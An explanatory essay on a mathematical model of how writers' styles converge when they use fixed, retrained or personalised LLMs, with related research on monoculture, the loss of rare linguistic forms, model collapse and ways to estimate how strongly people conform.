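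Retraining can also change the distance between writers if they conform to different degrees. Suppose λ is 0.8 for the Edinburgh writer and 0.2 for the Glasgow writer. They end up 38 points apart with a fixed LLM and about 13 points apart with a retrained one. If we swap the two values, they end up 2 points apart with a fixed LLM and about 13 with a retrained one. The writers who conform least have the most influence on the retrained LLM, because their texts keep more of their own style.

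### Personalised LLMs

In the third version, each writer has a personal copy of the LLM. Developers update it partly on that writer's own text, with a weight of ρ, and partly on everyone's. The table gives the results for the two writers, with λ = 0.5 throughout:

| Version | Edinburgh writer's use of "small" | Glasgow writer's use of "small" | Gap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred styles | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.086 |
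| Fixed LLM | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 0.027 |
| LLM retrained on both writers | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.021 |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 0.048 |
| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.086 |

Personalisation preserves diversity whenever ρ is above zero, because each LLM keeps part of its own user's style. The share of the original gap that survives is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). Personalisation works less well when the pull to conform is strong. With λ = 0.9 and ρ = 2/3, a quarter of the gap survives, compared with a tenth under a shared LLM.

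With ρ = 1, the LLM eventually writes exactly as its user does. That protects the Glasgow writer's "wee" but doesn't help him write a letter to an employer who expects standard English. Personalisation also protects only the styles people already have, and a child who learns to write with a chatbot may not have one for it to copy.

Some evidence suggests that personalisation works in practice. In examples from *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), suggestions based on samples of a writer's work followed the style of those samples. Without samples, the suggestions repeated the task instructions and used generic words such as "leverage".

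Supplying samples or instructions takes effort, however, and Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) built a different mathematical model around this problem in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. Their users don't want to conform, but each decides how much to tell the AI, and getting a closer match to their preferences takes more effort. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes their warning of a "death spiral" if developers train each AI on the last one's output. If effort is the main cause of homogenisation, letting people upload samples of their writing, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, might do more for diversity than persuading them to value their own style.

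### The price of monoculture

So far, λ has been a given. Thejaswi and colleagues next let each writer choose a λ once and for all, with a fixed LLM. The choice depends on three quantities:

- b, the reward for writing like the LLM, for example because readers find the text clearer
- c, the cost of departing from one's own preferred style
- θ, the value of being different from other writers

A writer who conforms also makes everyone else less distinctive, even those who ignore the LLM, because distinctiveness depends on how much writers differ from one another. The writer has no reason to consider that loss, much as a driver entering a crowded city has no reason to consider the delay to other drivers.

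If all writers have the same b, c and θ, each one chooses

λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

while the level that would be best for the whole group is

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

Either value is zero if its numerator is negative. The price of monoculture is the diversity at the best level divided by the diversity at the level people choose. Here are three cases with made-up values:

| b | c | θ | λ that writers choose | λ that is best for the group | Price of monoculture | Loss of well-being per writer |
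|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 36 | 0.03 |

(Calculated from the paper's formulas. The units of well-being are arbitrary but the same in each row.)

In the second case, each writer makes the best individual choice, yet everyone would be better off if nobody conformed. In the third, the price is far higher, but the loss of well-being is the smallest of the three. Thejaswi and colleagues emphasise that the price can grow without limit. However, it measures lost diversity, not harm, and it becomes extreme when c is small, meaning writers hardly mind giving up their own style.

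Research on hiring, where many firms may rely on the same algorithm, measures welfare directly and finds that the loss is limited. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise concludes that the loss is modest when firms can choose whether to adopt a common algorithm. The harms may be different in writing, but these results are a reason not to equate uniformity with harm.

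The formulas for the price also assume that no two writers differ from the LLM in the same direction. The Edinburgh and Glasgow writers do, since both use "wee" more than the LLM does. If the Edinburgh writer conforms a little more, she moves further from the Glasgow writer and makes him more distinctive. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on others can reverse like this. The reversal would be common in practice, because people who share a dialect differ from the LLM in similar ways. They may also value sounding like one another, but the equations include no reward for that.

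Accounting for readers could also change the result. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that if readers enjoy variety, writers exceed the level of conformity that is best for everyone by even more than the formulas suggest. But readers also benefit from clear text, which would raise that level.

### Invented writers and fixed preferences

Thejaswi and colleagues illustrated the three versions with simulations of 100 writers and ten features over 200 rounds. They drew the styles, λ (between 0 and 1) and α (between 0.05 and 0.5) at random. Average divergence started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 with a shared, retrained LLM. With personalised LLMs, it ended at 0.095 for ρ = 2/3 and 0.171 for ρ = 1. The two-thirds loss under the shared LLM depends on the assumption that the average pull to conform is 0.5, so it is not a forecast. Thejaswi and colleagues say that their parameters are not estimates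 of real convergence.

The most important assumption is that preferred styles never change, so every writer would drift back to the original r if the LLM disappeared. But if preferences slowly followed habits, so that the Glasgow writer came to prefer "small" after using it for years, his target would keep moving, and with a fixed LLM both writers would eventually reach 90%, even with a small λ.

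Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effects of using AI last. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a seven-day experiment with 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks. When they stopped using it, their performance returned to normal, but their ideas remained more alike than before. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no such convergence in student essays, even while the students had access to AI, and signs of AI text vanished once they wrote without it. The first experiment compared ideas and the second compared essays, so the results could both be right.

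In the model, the writers also influence one another only through the LLM. In reality, the Glasgow writer hears "wee" from his neighbours every day, which would help keep it in his writing. But colleagues who read each other's reports may also come to write more alike without any LLM. Thejaswi et al. list colleagues, reviewers and the media among the influences they leave out.

### Losing rare forms

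In these equations, no form can die out while someone still prefers it, because every writer keeps a share of the original style. *Losing our Tail, Again*, a position paper by Eva Vanmassenhove of Tilburg University, argues that multilingual LLMs do lose rare words and grammatical forms (the "tail" of the title), and lose more with each round of training on machine-generated text.

A form can vanish by chance. Suppose an LLM uses a word in one of every thousand sentences on average, and developers train the next LLM from scratch on a thousand of its sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the new LLM can't learn it. Speakers sometimes need the forms at risk. In earlier experiments by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, translation systems usually turned the English "president" into the masculine French "président". Under repeated training, they lost the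 feminine plural "présidentes", which French speakers need when all the presidents are women.

Vanmassenhove also warns against judging diversity from single texts. Each text can have a richer vocabulary while the texts become more alike, as happened in the Cornell experiment. This is a good reason to measure divergence between writers, as Thejaswi and colleagues do. Vanmassenhove's position paper reports no new experiment. She accepts that future LLMs may avoid some of these losses, and that others may regard what she considers flattening as efficiency.

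Recent experiments support part of the argument. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, repeatedly trained five small LLMs on their own output, with no human text added. After ten rounds, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, used connecting words such as "however" more than twice as often, while its use of questions fell by 92% and passives by 56%. A feature's grammatical complexity predicted its decline better than its initial rarity did, so chance alone doesn't explain the losses.

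Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-2 for nine rounds. The number of different words in a 13,000-word sample fell by 24%. But the effective number of words, calculated from the square of each word's share of the sample, rose by almost 90%, because the most common words became less dominant. Both measures fell when GPT-2 generated its training text at a temperature of 0.7, and both rose at 1.25. A claim that LLMs make language less diverse therefore needs to specify the measure and the temperature setting. As with whole languages, the number of different words is the better guide to whether rare forms such as "présidentes" survive.

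### How much training text comes from machines

Outside such experiments, developers train models on a mixture of human and machine-made text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

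On these figures, English is more exposed than other languages, although Jarvis and colleagues expect small languages to suffer first. Both can be true, because the non-English group combines German and Japanese with Fijian, and the smallest languages may have much higher shares than the group as a whole. The figures also include pages that an LLM only edited.

Jarvis and colleagues ran a small test, adding text generated by GPT-2 to samples of several European and Asian languages. They report that the languages GPT-2 handled worst shifted most towards the rest. But they call the result preliminary, and the two most affected languages were Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text online. They also note that such tests leave out the safeguard of users choosing the language. A person who asks for an answer in Yoruba normally gets one in Yoruba, so users' requests keep a language in an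 LLM's output.

In the equations, a preferred style anchors the writer, and human text can anchor an LLM in much the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when LLMs train only on machine-made text, but that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) lists research in which keeping the old data alongside the new also protected LLMs. How much human text is enough remains unsettled, though *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that developers need more than earlier work implied.

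### Putting a number on λ

Researchers could estimate λ from three measurements of the same feature. For a writer who has settled into using an LLM:

λ = (p − r)/(q − r)

For the Glasgow writer, this is (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.5. To find r, researchers would need writing from before the person used an LLM. To find q, they would give the LLM the same tasks and let it write alone. To find p, they would collect the person's assisted writing after several months. A shorter study could overstate the lasting effect, because diversity in the simulations dipped below its final level after about five rounds and then partly recovered.

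Existing experiments give only a rough idea of the size of λ. In the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, the variance in complexity usually fell by 16 to 51%. The model multiplies variance by (1 − λ)², so these drops imply a λ of about 0.08 to 0.30. The estimate is loose because their complexity score is not a simple share like the use of "small".

The pull seems stronger when people start from an LLM's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited such drafts to suit their own style. The edited texts were more varied than the LLM's drafts but still closer to them than to the participants' unassisted writing, which suggests a λ above 0.5. A person who writes first and then asks for corrections may therefore keep much more of their style than one who edits an LLM's draft.

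A single average would hide large differences between people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which essays by heavy LLM users formed a tight cluster, away from essays that people wrote without one. Essays by people who only asked the LLM for advice stayed close to the unaided ones. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were not significantly less satisfied with them. In the terms of the price of monoculture, their c may be low.

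Published writing could help estimate how far a whole profession has moved towards an LLM's style. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) measures how clearly research abstracts reveal their authors' native languages. These clues have weakened since LLMs arrived, but they weaken more when an LLM rewrites every abstract. Dividing the first drop by the second would give a rough estimate for researchers, if nothing else had changed their writing in the meantime.

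Even a good estimate of λ would not be enough to predict the effect of retraining. That also depends on how much users' text goes into each new LLM and whose text it is, which only the developers know.
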